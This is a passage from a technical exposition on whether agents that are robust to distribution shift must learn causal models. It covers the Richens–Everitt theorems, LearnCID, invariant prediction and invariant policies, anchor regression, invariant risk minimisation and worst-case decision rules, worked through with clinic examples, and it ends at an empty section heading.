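One reason to doubt that such adaptability requires a causal model is that many AI systems adapt to new tasks without being designed to learn causal models. They may succeed because of other *inductive biases*, which are assumptions built into a learning method about what patterns to expect. Richens and Everitt therefore do not assume that an agent reasons causally. They try to derive the causal model from the agent's behaviour.

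### The theorems and their assumptions

The theorems use a *policy oracle*, an idealised agent that is told which intervention has occurred and returns a policy for it. The oracle is optimal if these policies always have zero regret.

By Theorem 1, an optimal oracle's policies determine the causal graph and the mechanisms of all the variables upstream of utility, for almost all environments that meet the assumptions below. These variables include those that affect utility only through the decision, such as the symptom in Town A, which matters only because the clinic sees it.

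Theorem 2 covers policies with a regret of up to $\delta$ in each environment. These policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in its probabilities shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The model's graph may lack some arrows that represent weak effects.

Theorem 3 is the converse result that a correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy after any soft intervention, for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables. If the probabilities in the model are off by at most a small $\varepsilon$, the regret grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

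Theorems 1 and 2 depend on several assumptions:

- There is one decision and one utility, and every variable has finitely many possible values.
- The decision is unmediated.
- The task is domain dependent, so some shifts change the best policy.
- The model's variables include every common cause of any two of them. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows what the variables are and knows the utility function.
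- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot see. It also copes when someone withholds some of its usual observations.

Richens and Everitt argue that assuming the oracle knows each shift strengthens the case rather than restricting it further. An agent that copes with shifts without being told about them could also cope when told, by ignoring the information. So whatever an agent needs when it knows the shift, it also needs when it doesn't.

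We can describe an environment by a list of numbers: the probabilities in its mechanisms and the values of its utility function. "Almost all" means that the theorems can fail only for a set of lists with zero volume, so an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions involve exact coincidences. For example, exposure to smoke might make one disease more common and another less common, with effects on utility that cancel exactly. The best policy would then give no sign that smoke affects either disease.

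When Richens and Everitt say that an agent "must have learned" a causal model, they mean that its policies across all the interventions carry the same information as the model. This is a claim about the agent's behaviour and doesn't establish how the agent works internally.

Theorems 2 and 3 together imply that an agent that is robust at one task has enough information to perform any other task that depends on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest this might help explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make it possible to learn one. If the training data leave the model undetermined, the agent cannot become fully robust either.

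### How the proof works

The proof shows how an outsider could reconstruct the model by watching when the agent changes its decision. In Town A, suppose the outsider knows the utility function but doesn't know how common the disease is or whether the symptom causes it. The outsider first works out $p$, the probability of illness after $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$.

The outsider asks the doctor for the best policy under a mixture of two interventions. With probability $q$, something gives the patient the symptom, $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$. Otherwise, something gives the patient the disease, $\mathrm{do}(Y = 1)$. The doctor knows $q$ but cannot see the symptom, because its absence would reveal which intervention the patient had received. A patient is then ill with probability $qp + (1 - q)$, so treatment has an expected utility of

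$$2\,[qp + (1-q)] - 1 = 1 - 2q(1-p)$$

When $q$ is 0, everyone is ill and the doctor should treat. When $q$ is 1, only 30% are ill and the doctor should not. In between, the two decisions are equally good when

$$q = \frac{1}{2 - 2p}$$

With $p = 0.3$, the critical value of $q$ is $1/1.4$, or about 0.714. An outsider who sees the doctor stop treating at this value can solve the equation for $p$ and get 0.3. Richens and Everitt locate the switch by drawing $q$ at random many times and recording the share of draws in which the doctor chooses the decision that is best under the second intervention. That share approaches the critical value as the number of draws grows.

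The next step is to repeat the procedure with $\mathrm{do}(X = 0)$. If the symptom has no effect on the disease, the answer will be the same.

| Interventions in the mixture | Switch in Town A | Switch in Town B |
|---|---|---|
| do(X = 1), weight q, and do(Y = 1) | 0.714, so p = 0.30 | None |
| do(X = 1), weight q, and do(Y = 0) | None | 0.792, so p = 0.63 |
| do(X = 0), weight q, and do(Y = 1) | 0.714, so p = 0.30 | 0.554, so p = 0.10 |

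In Town A, illness is equally likely whether the symptom is forced on or off, so the symptom is not a cause of the disease, and 30% is the prevalence. In Town B, the probability of illness changes from 0.10 to 0.63, so there must be an arrow from the symptom to the disease. The outsider has to choose a second intervention under which a different decision is best, and domain dependence guarantees that one exists. In Town B, for example, the doctor should treat after either $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$ or $\mathrm{do}(Y = 1)$, so mixing these two never changes the decision.

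The general calculation has the same form. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage of one decision over another under an intervention that fixes every variable. The utility function alone gives $\Delta$. Let $Q$ be the unknown advantage of the same decision under the intervention of interest. At the switching point $qQ + (1-q)\Delta = 0$, so

$$Q = \Delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)$$

In Town A, treating an ill patient has an advantage of 1 over not treating, so $Q = 1 - 1.4 = -0.4$. This equals $2p - 1$, which again gives $p = 0.3$.

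The outsider can now move upstream. Suppose mosquitoes spread the disease in Town A, so that 40% of patients from areas with mosquitoes are ill and 10% of the others. Neither the clinic nor the outsider can observe where patients come from. By forcing exposure on and then off, the outsider finds switches at $q = 0.833$ and $q = 0.556$, which correspond to the 40% and the 10%. When nobody intervenes on exposure, the switch is at 0.714 and the overall rate of illness is 30%. If a share $z$ of patients come from areas with mosquitoes, then

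$$0.4z + 0.1(1 - z) = 0.3$$

so $z$ is two thirds. The doctor's decisions have revealed a fact about a variable that is two steps from the utility and that nobody in the story observes.

The same step works for the causes of exposure, then for their causes, and so on. At each stage, the outsider already knows the mechanisms between the new variable and the utility, so only one probability is unknown. If a variable has more than two values, a local intervention merges all but one of them, which again leaves one unknown. To test whether a variable is a direct cause, the outsider holds all the others fixed and checks whether changing it makes a difference. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* presents the intuition as an induction. To control its utility under all disturbances, an agent has to take into account what affects the utility directly, then what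 affects those variables, and so on.

The symptom in Town A requires a slightly different method because it affects utility only through the decision. The outsider lets the doctor see the symptom again. Suppose the outsider makes a patient ill with probability $q$, leaving the symptom to develop or not, and otherwise keeps the patient well but gives them the symptom. If ill patients show the symptom with probability $r$, then among those who show it the ill outnumber the well when $qr > 1 - q$. The doctor therefore starts treating these patients at $q = 1/(1 + r)$. In Town A treatment starts at $q = 0.556$, which gives $r = 0.8$, the correct rate. A similar mixture recovers the 20% rate for well patients, which completes the reconstruction of the clinic.

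### Agents that make mistakes

A doctor who tolerates some regret may switch too early or too late. Suppose the doctor in Town A tolerates a regret of 0.05. Treating everyone yields $1 - 1.4q$, which is within 0.05 of zero when $q$ lies between 0.679 and 0.75. The switch may therefore occur anywhere in this range, and the outsider's estimate of $p$ may be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.33. If the doctor tolerates a regret of 0.40, treating everyone is acceptable even after $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$, so the switch may never happen.

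The uncertainty also affects the graph. An outsider who gets slightly different estimates of $p$ for $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$ and $\mathrm{do}(X = 0)$ can't tell whether the symptom has a weak effect or the doctor was careless. Richens and Everitt add an arrow only when the possible ranges don't overlap, so their approximate graph contains no false arrows but can miss effects that are small relative to the regret. The phrase "almost all" in the theorem is therefore only partly reassuring. It excludes exact cancellations, which have zero probability, but near-cancellations have positive probability, and only an agent with very low regret would reveal them.

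To see how quickly errors grow with regret, Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 environments with two yes-or-no variables, $X$ and $Y$, that the agent couldn't observe. They chose the probabilities, the utility function and the direction of the arrow at random for each environment. The agent chose between two decisions and knew which was better, but picked at random whenever the worse one was within its permitted regret. The method still found the right graph in about 90% of environments when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. Guessing the direction would have been right half the time. The errors appeared to grow more slowly than in proportion to the regret.

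This is encouraging for the reconstruction method, but the test was easy. There were only two variables, the method received the true utility function, and the agent calculated its decisions from the true model. The simulation is therefore evidence about how much an outsider can learn from a nearly optimal agent, but it does not show that training produces such agents.

Richens and Everitt suggest a medical setting for the method. Two diseases cannot be observed, but doctors can cure either one. A doctor decides whether to give pain relief, which works better for some combinations of diseases than for others. By curing one disease at a time and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change, an outsider could work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

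Richens and Everitt note that the doctor might find each new policy by trial and error. The outsider's method would still work, but the doctor could have learned the causal model from how the new patients responded, rather than knowing it beforehand. They therefore limit their claim about what an agent must already have learned to agents that adapt without retraining.

### Causal discovery within transfer learning

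*Transfer learning* means using data from one environment, the source, to perform well in another, the target. Data from the target is usually scarce. For example, a hospital may have scans from a new machine but no confirmed diagnoses for them.

The theorems imply that a transfer method can produce a low-regret policy for every local intervention only if its data determine the causal model. The method's policies depend only on that data, and the policies determine the causal model, so the data must determine it too. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem within transfer learning.

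In the simple case of the two towns, the records before the shift are identical, so no method that uses only these records can cope with every intervention on the symptom and the disease. An extra assumption or a different kind of data would help, but a larger sample or more computing power would not. For example, if we assume that the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus independent noise, we can infer the direction of an arrow from observations alone.

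Even data without diagnoses can be enough if they come from the shifted environment. Suppose a vaccine wipes out the disease. The share of patients with the symptom falls from 38% to 20% in Town A, where the disease caused some of the symptoms, but stays at 38% in Town B, where it caused none. A clinic that knows what the vaccine did can tell which town it is in by counting symptoms before and after the vaccination.

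Researchers have worked out in many settings when data can and cannot determine a causal graph. Richens and Everitt propose converting these results into limits on transfer learning. The limits rule out only methods that cope with all local interventions, and a method that has to cope with just a few may need much less causal information.

### Two older results

Two earlier bodies of theory might seem to have shown already that robust agents need causal models. Richens and Everitt explain why neither did.

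Pearl's *causal hierarchy* sorts questions into three levels. Observational questions are about what we would see, such as how likely illness is among patients with the symptom. Interventional questions are about what would happen if we acted, such as how likely illness would be if we gave everyone the symptom. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard presented the *causal hierarchy theorem* in 2022, which shows that the answers to all the observational questions almost never settle all the interventional ones. The two towns are an example, since all their observational probabilities are the same but the effects of $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$ differ.

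But a decision-maker doesn't need to answer every interventional question. A clinic needs to know which decision is best after each shift, and this seems to require much less. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't establish whether an agent could know the best policy for every shift without knowing the rest of the causal model. It also covers only what follows from observations, whereas an agent may have run experiments. Theorem 1 fills the gap by showing that the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions almost always determine the answer to every interventional question about the variables upstream of utility. This result does not extend to counterfactual questions.

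*Transportability theory*, which Pearl and Bareinboim developed from 2011, is closer to the practical problem. It specifies when someone can calculate the expected utility of a decision in a new environment from old data and some knowledge of the causal graphs. For example, a clinic in Town A may know that the disease causes the symptom and that only the prevalence differs in a neighbouring town. It can then calculate the best policy there from the neighbour's prevalence and its own figures for how often ill and well patients show the symptom. If it didn't know which mechanisms differed, it could not justify this calculation.

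Transportability theory gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but only for reasoners whose assumptions all take the form of knowledge about causal graphs. Deep learning methods make other assumptions, which may be good enough to find a low-regret policy in many practical tasks. Using transportability theory to prove that agents need causal knowledge would therefore assume the conclusion. Richens and Everitt avoid this because their theorems don't restrict how the agent arrives at its policies.

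### When actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions are unmediated allows diagnosis and prediction but excludes most of what we would normally call acting, such as steering a car, running a factory or treating an infectious disease. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases because the assumption served mainly to simplify the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves such an extension. Its algorithm, LearnCID, also appears in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025).

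LearnCID queries an optimal policy oracle in the same way as before. It mixes two interventions, finds the weight at which the best decision changes, and uses that weight to calculate an unknown probability. It starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works upstream. For each variable, it fixes the possible causes at different values and checks whether the variable's probabilities change. Knowing the direct causes of some variables in advance can reduce the work.

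Ceriscioli and Mohan consider a single agent that guesses the value of a variable $A$ and earns 1 if it is correct. The guess affects another variable, $B$, and the algorithm has to find out whether $B$ affects $A$. In fact, $A$ is 0 with probability 0.7 when $B$ is 0, and with probability 0.1 when $B$ is 1. The algorithm first fixes $B$ at 0, which makes 0 the best guess. It then mixes this intervention with one that sets $A$ to 1. The best guess changes when the weight on the first intervention is 5/7, or 0.714, which gives the correct probability of 0.7. The switching point is the same as in Town A because both cases have a 70–30 split. Repeating the procedure with $B$ fixed at 1 gives 0.1 instead of 0.7, so $B$ must be a cause of $A$.

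This example also suggests why mediation is less of an obstacle than it seems. The guess can influence $A$ only through $B$, so once an intervention fixes $B$, the guess has no influence on $A$ and the problem is effectively unmediated.

The algorithm needs more assumptions than the earlier theorems. Like them, it requires one decision and one utility, a known utility function, and an agent that adapts to every mixture of local interventions. It also requires that the decision affects utility directly and that no action is best in every state. The most demanding new assumption is that the algorithm is given the variables that the decision affects directly, their other causes, and the mechanism of each. In the example, it is given how the guess affects $B$. So an outsider using this version of LearnCID must already know the immediate effects of the agent's actions, which are what distinguish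 a mediated task from an unmediated one. The algorithm then recovers the rest of the environment. The workshop version also assumes that the agent is optimal and leaves agents with some regret to future work.

In another example, two agents cooperate to maximise the same utility. One decides without observing anything, and the other sees a variable $Z$. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the second agent's policy as a fixed mechanism and ask an oracle only about the first agent's decisions. This is enough to find the missing arrows, such as the one from $X$ to $Y$, and their mechanisms. The full model can then be used to calculate the best policies for both agents after any shift, so one robust agent's decisions can provide the information another agent would need. The method as described requires the second agent's policy to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where that agent also adapts to each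 intervention.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. They take two consecutive time steps, treat the earlier decision as a variable with a fixed policy, and recover how the variables affect one another within a step and from one step to the next. This yields the transition model, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and the action. Two steps are enough for the whole process if the mechanisms stay the same over time, but if they change, the resulting model can be wrong for other steps. For example, watering a field on two rainy days makes no difference to how wet the soil is, so the algorithm would find no arrow from irrigation to soil moisture, even though that arrow exists in the dry season.

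Both of Richens and Everitt's main tests are worked examples with known answers, and neither involves a trained agent. In the worst case, the number of questions for the oracle grows at least as fast as $n^2 b^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $b$ is the largest number of values that any of them can take. For 20 yes-or-no variables, $n^2 b^n$ is already about 400 million. Richens and Everitt hope that people will one day extract understandable causal models from AI systems that control things we don't fully understand, such as hot plasmas. Judging by these figures, that would require the more efficient algorithms they call for.

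### The demand for complete robustness

No real agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions. These mixtures include cases where everyone is ill but nobody has the symptom, and changes to hidden variables that no doctor has thought of. A critic may therefore accept the theorems but deny that they apply to any person or machine.

Richens and Everitt list this among the limitations of their work. They reply that robustness to a smaller set of shifts should still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They offer this as an expectation and do not prove it, but the clinic shows why it is plausible. Suppose the clinic in Town A adapts perfectly to any change in prevalence and to nothing else. An outsider sees it start treating patients with the symptom when prevalence passes 20%, and start treating everybody when prevalence passes 80%. If $s_1$ and $s_0$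 are the shares of ill and well patients who show the symptom, these switches imply that

$$0.2\,s_1 = 0.8\,s_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,(1 - s_1) = 0.2\,(1 - s_0)$$

The only solution is $s_1 = 0.8$ and $s_0 = 0.2$, so we can recover the whole mechanism of the symptom from the clinic's policies. We can also recover the direction of the causal arrow, because in Town B, setting the prevalence from outside breaks the link between symptom and disease. A perfectly adapted clinic there would ignore the symptom and treat everybody once prevalence passed 50%.

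The outsider, however, learns nothing about the mosquitoes. An agent can respond perfectly to each new prevalence without knowing what caused it, and a clinic that is told the prevalence every week does not need to find out. In this example, the causal knowledge an agent must have depends on which shifts it can handle.

The theorems also imply that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under at least one mixture of local interventions. For example, a clinic in Town A that believes the symptom causes the disease will lose 0.40 per patient if something in the water gives everyone the symptom. However, we can't infer from the theorems how likely any particular shift is.

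## The case for one policy that never has to change

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that adopt a suitable new policy after each shift. A decision-maker could instead look for a single policy that does acceptably well in every environment, so that nobody has to notice a shift or work out how to respond. If the task is domain dependent, no single policy can have zero regret everywhere, so people who take this approach usually aim for the best worst-case performance.

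### Finding relations that stay the same

A policy should keep working if it relies only on relations that the shifts don't change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for finding such relations in data from several environments. By modularity, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same as long as the shifts don't change the mechanism of $Y$, but the distribution of $Y$ given some other set of variables may change.

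Suppose an irritant in the air of the two towns with identical records gives the symptom to half of the people who would not otherwise have it. In Town B, where the symptom causes the disease, 63% of patients with the symptom and 10% of the others are ill, as before, so the clinic's rule is still best. In Town A, where the disease causes the symptom, 90% of ill patients and 60% of well ones now have the symptom. Only 39% of patients with the symptom are ill, and treating them loses 0.15 per patient, averaged over all patients.

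The overall rate of illness in Town A is still 30%. If the clinic wants a rule that stays safe whatever happens to the symptom, it must ignore the symptom and treat nobody. It then always earns 0, giving up the 0.10 per patient that the old rule earns when the air is clean.

This reasoning used the causal direction, which a clinic may not know. *Invariant causal prediction* replaces that knowledge with a statistical test on every subset $S$ of the possible causes. In the linear version, a subset passes if the data are compatible with an equation of the form

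$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k \in S} b_k X_k^e + \varepsilon^e$$

with the same coefficients and the same distribution of the error $\varepsilon$ in every environment $e$, and with errors independent of the variables in $S$. A quick way to run the test is to fit one regression to all the data and check whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method then returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

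If the tests have a significance level of $\alpha$, the returned set $\hat S$ contains only true direct causes $S^*$ with high probability:

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This follows because the set of true causes fails its test with probability at most $\alpha$. When it passes, any variable outside it is missing from at least one passing set, so the method cannot return that variable. The bound doesn't depend on the number of other subsets.

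In Town A, the symptom fails the test on records from before and after the irritant, while the empty set passes because the rate of illness hasn't changed. The method correctly returns no causes. In Town B, the rate of illness rises from 30% to 47%, so the empty set fails, the symptom passes, and the method returns the symptom. Records from both periods can therefore distinguish the towns even if nobody knows what the irritant did.

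Peters and colleagues give a real example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experimental data than in the observational data, so the empty set failed. The difference was no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene. The method therefore returns either the second gene or nothing, depending on which other sets of genes pass.

The guarantee protects against selecting false causes, but the method can still miss true ones. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so the method returns no causes. The method also requires the mechanism of $Y$ to stay the same. If prevalence changes in Town A, both the overall rate of illness and the rate among patients with the symptom change, so no subset passes. Invariance therefore does not solve the prevalence shift the clinic faced earlier.

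### Invariant policies

Saengkyongam and colleagues extend the idea from prediction to decisions in which some relevant variables are hidden. (If the decision-maker observes them all, ordinary optimisation suffices.) They add a node $e$ for the environment to the causal graph, with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms vary. A set of observed features is *d-invariant* if it d-separates the environment from the reward in the graph where only those features have arrows to the action. An invariant policy uses only the features in such a set.

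In the main example, the environment $e$ can reverse the sign of $\gamma$, the coefficient that relates $X^1$ to the hidden variable $U$. The environment also affects the other observed feature, $X^2$ (the superscripts are labels, not powers). $X^2$ affects the reward $R$ directly, so observing it blocks the path $e \to X^2 \to R$. $X^1$ is a common effect of $e$ and $U$, so observing it opens the path $e \to X^1 \leftarrow U \to R$. Therefore, $\{X^2\}$ is d-invariant, and no set containing $X^1$ is.

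An invariant policy can use a feature that doesn't cause the reward but shares a hidden cause with it, as long as the feature's relation to the reward stays the same across environments.

If a set of features is d-invariant, the expected reward of each action given those features is the same in every environment. The policy that does best with those features in the observed environments is therefore also the best policy using them in unseen ones. Choosing between d-invariant sets is harder. In one counterexample, two pairs of features are each d-invariant but no larger set is, and the pair that works better in training may work worse later. Saengkyongam and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every hidden variable affects the reward directly.

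They then compare the best invariant policy with all other policies. In every environment, the best invariant policy does at least as well as always taking the same action. It also has the best worst-case reward of any policy if the environments are varied enough. The exact condition is that for every environment there is another with the same distribution of observed features, in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables. In that second environment, $X^1$ is no more useful than random noise, so a policy that relies on it cannot beat the best invariant policy.

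### What invariance costs

Suppose again that $X^2$ has no effect, so that the reward is $U$ for action 0 and $-U$ for action 1, plus noise. With $U$ and the noise in $X^1$ standard normal, the policy that takes action 0 exactly when $X^1$ is positive earns on average

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}$$

This gives the earlier figures of 0.56 for $\gamma = 1$ and −0.56 for $\gamma = -1$. An invariant policy has to ignore $X^1$, so it earns 0 in both environments. An agent that knows $\gamma$ can reverse its rule when the sign changes and earn 0.56 in both.

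No fixed policy can guarantee more than 0 here, because changing the sign of $\gamma$ turns any gain into an equal loss. The invariant policy is therefore the right choice for someone who must commit to one policy and wants the best worst-case result. It avoids the loss of 0.56 but gives up all of the possible gain.

The invariant policy loses less reward when a stable feature is informative. Suppose that $X^2$ is also standard normal and that the reward is $X^2 + U$ for action 0 and $-(X^2 + U)$ for action 1, plus noise. The best policy for $\gamma = 1$ then takes action 0 when $X^2 + X^1/2$ is positive, while the invariant policy depends only on the sign of $X^2$.

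| Average reward | $X^2$ irrelevant, $\gamma = 1$ | $X^2$ irrelevant, $\gamma = -1$ | $X^2$ useful, $\gamma = 1$ | $X^2$ useful, $\gamma = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for $\gamma = 1$ | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Invariant policy | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent that knows $\gamma$ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Invariance can also be stricter than necessary. If $X^2$ is irrelevant and $\gamma$ varies but is never negative, acting on the sign of $X^1$ is always optimal. The invariance criterion excludes this rule because the relation between $X^1$ and the reward changes, even though the rule never has to. If $\gamma$ can be 0, worst-case reward doesn't favour the rule either, because it and a policy that ignores $X^1$ both earn 0 in the worst case, although the rule earns more whenever $\gamma$ is positive.

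### Learning an invariant policy from old data

Data from an earlier policy can make a d-invariant set look unstable. If the old policy used $X^1$, the environment could affect the reward through $X^1$ and the action, even when the relation between $X^2$ and the reward is stable for policies that use only $X^2$. Saengkyongam and colleagues solve this by resampling. To test a set $S$, they pick a test policy $\pi^S$ that uses only the features in $S$, and weight each record by

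$$\frac{\pi^S(a \mid x)}{\pi^0(a \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^0$ is the old policy. Records of actions that the test policy would take more often get more weight, so the resampled data resemble data from the test policy. They then predict the reward from $S$ and test whether the errors have the same mean in every environment. The full algorithm does this for every subset of features, finds the best policy for each subset that passes, and returns the one with the highest estimated reward.

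In 500 simulated repetitions of the two-feature example, the test kept accepting $\{X^2\}$ as the sample grew from 1,000 to 81,000 observations, but accepted the other sets less and less often. It also rejected these other sets more often when the data came from more environments, even with the same total number of observations.

Saengkyongam and colleagues also tried the method on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies considerably between patients. Their data cover about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents, and include the best dose for each patient. The policy recommends a low, medium or high dose, and the reward depends on how far the recommendation is from the patient's best dose. The data don't record the continent, so the researchers sorted the groups into four clusters by the racial make-up of their patients and treated each cluster as an environment.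 They kept the ten most predictive features (four demographic, four clinical and two genetic). They then trained policies on three clusters and tested them on the fourth, holding out each cluster in turn.

On the original data, the invariant policies did about as well as policies that ignored the environments. In a second version, the researchers removed the two genetic features and added an artificial one whose relation to them varied between clusters. The invariant method did better than the alternatives in most test clusters, and nearly matched a version set up to exclude the artificial feature. In one cluster it failed to reject the artificial feature, possibly because the feature's relation to the reward varied too little among the other three.

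The study therefore shows that the method can cope with an unstable feature, but the researchers had to add the instability themselves. As the failure in one cluster illustrates, a relation that was stable in all the training environments may still change in the next one. No test on the training data can rule this out, so Saengkyongam and colleagues have to assume that it doesn't happen.

Thams (2022), in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, defends a weaker version of this assumption. A drug may have roughly the same effect in different health systems, while the way doctors decide who gets it may differ a lot. Causal effects are therefore plausibly more stable than correlations due to common causes. But Thams acknowledges that this is only an assumption, and the causal effect itself changes in the earlier example of the drug-resistant disease.

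### Shifts of limited size

Strict invariance protects against arbitrarily large changes in the unstable features. If the changes are likely to be moderate, a decision-maker can use those features with caution. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters published in 2021, does this for linear prediction. An *anchor* is an observed variable that comes from outside the system and shifts other variables, such as the laboratory that processed a blood sample. If $r = Y - bX$ is the prediction error and $A$ is an anchor that marks the environment, the method chooses $b$ to minimise

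$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]^2\big]$$

The first term measures how much the errors vary within an environment, and the second how much their average differs between environments. Ordinary regression corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the average error the same across environments.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the severity $Y$ of an illness, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from a blood reading $X = Y + A$. Half of its records come from a laboratory that reads one unit too high and half from one that reads one unit too low. The quantity to minimise is then $(1-b)^2 + \lambda b^2$, so the best coefficient is

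$$b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

| Average squared error | Laboratory off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\lambda = 1$, $b = 0.5$) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| Anchor regression ($\lambda = 4$, $b = 0.2$) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Ignoring the reading ($b = 0$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In general, anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error over shifts up to $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times as large as those in the training data. With $\lambda = 4$, the hospital is protected against laboratory readings that are off by up to 2. As $\lambda$ grows, the estimate approaches an invariant one, which in this example ignores the reading.

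The guarantee covers shifts that add something to the variables, in directions present in the training data. It doesn't cover a change in how strongly one variable depends on another, such as the reversal of $\gamma$. The hospital must also decide how large a shift to expect. Joint work included in Thams extends the approach to shifts in a hidden variable that can be measured only indirectly, through proxies.

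### Learning what to hold invariant

All these methods start from a list of meaningful variables, but the raw inputs for images or text are pixels or characters, and no subset of pixels is likely to be invariant. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable variables at the same time as the predictor. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. Among these representations, it picks the one with the lowest training error.

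The condition is easier to meet by accident than it looks. Suppose $Y$ and two noise terms, $N_1$ and $N_2$, are independent standard normal variables. There are two features, and neither has a stable relation to $Y$:

| Environment | First feature | Second feature | Sum of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $Y + N_1$ | $N_2$ | $Y + N_1 + N_2$ |
| Training 2 | $N_1$ | $Y + N_2$ | $Y + N_1 + N_2$ |
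| New | $-Y + N_1$ | $-Y + N_2$ | $-2Y + N_1 + N_2$ |

The sum has the same relation to $Y$ in both training environments. The best prediction from it is one third of the sum, which has an average squared error of 2/3, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. Among linear representations, invariant risk minimisation therefore selects the sum, but the error of this prediction rises to 3 in the new environment. Invariant causal prediction would not select the sum because it tests sets of the original features rather than combinations of them, and only the empty set would pass.

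Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that, in their linear model, invariant risk minimization is sure to discard the unstable features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, some representation that uses unstable features meets the method's invariance condition and has a lower training error than the truly invariant one. For nonlinear models, they constructed predictors that almost meet the condition in training but behave like ordinary, non-invariant predictors in environments that differ enough from the training ones.

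The full condition is also hard to compute, so the practical version of the method checks only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would reduce the error in some environment. Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro showed in 2021 that this weaker check can lead to worse predictions in new environments than ordinary training, even with unlimited data. These results show that a few training environments may not be enough to identify what is invariant when the method learns its own variables, but they don't undermine the idea of invariance itself.

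### Preparing for the worst case without a graph

A decision-maker can also skip the search for stable relations, list the environments that seem possible, and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them. This is the *maximin* rule:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_M^\pi[U]$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of possible environments and $U$ is again the utility. *Minimax regret* is a common alternative, which chooses the policy whose largest regret over the same environments is smallest.

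Suppose the clinic in Town A knows only that prevalence is between 10% and 50%. Each policy's utility is linear in prevalence, so its worst utility and its worst regret each occur at one end of the range.

| Policy | Earns at 10% | Earns at 50% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the symptom is present | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treat everybody | −0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
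| Treat if the symptom is absent | −0.70 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

Under maximin, the clinic should treat nobody, because that never loses anything. Under minimax regret, it should keep the old rule, which is at most 0.10 worse than the best policy, whereas treating nobody could be 0.30 worse. If the clinic can randomise, minimax regret favours treating a random three quarters of the patients with the symptom, which lowers the worst regret to 0.075. Randomising doesn't change the maximin choice.

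Maximin leaves out what the clinic could gain at higher prevalences. Its recommendation depends only on whether the lowest prevalence considered possible is above or below 20%, so a small change in that estimate can stop or restart all treatment. Minimax regret uses both ends of the range. If the top of the range is at most 80%, it ranks the old rule above treating nobody whenever the midpoint is above 20%.

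But minimax regret has a drawback that maximin doesn't: an option nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose the clinic could instead run a vaccination campaign, which would earn 0.30 per patient at a prevalence of 10% and lose 1 at 50%, changing linearly in between. The worst regret of the old rule rises to 0.40, because the campaign would have done that much better at 10%. The worst regret is still 0.30 for treating nobody, and it is 1.30 for the campaign. By minimax regret, the clinic should now treat nobody, even though the campaign that changed the choice has the highest worst regret of the three.

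Both rules need a set of possible environments. Distributionally robust optimisation usually takes all distributions within a chosen radius of the training distribution, which requires a measure of distance but no causal graph. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* points out that such a set can contain implausible distributions, such as ones with negative ages, and that guarding against them makes policies too cautious.

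In the clinic example, a fall in prevalence from 30% to 20% moves the distribution of patients by 0.10 in total variation, and the old rule then breaks even. But the distributions within 0.10 also include one in which a tenth of all patients move from "ill with the symptom" to "well with the symptom", and there the old rule would lose 0.10 per patient. A clinic that knows that only prevalence can change doesn't need to guard against this second shift.

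### Worst cases over several steps

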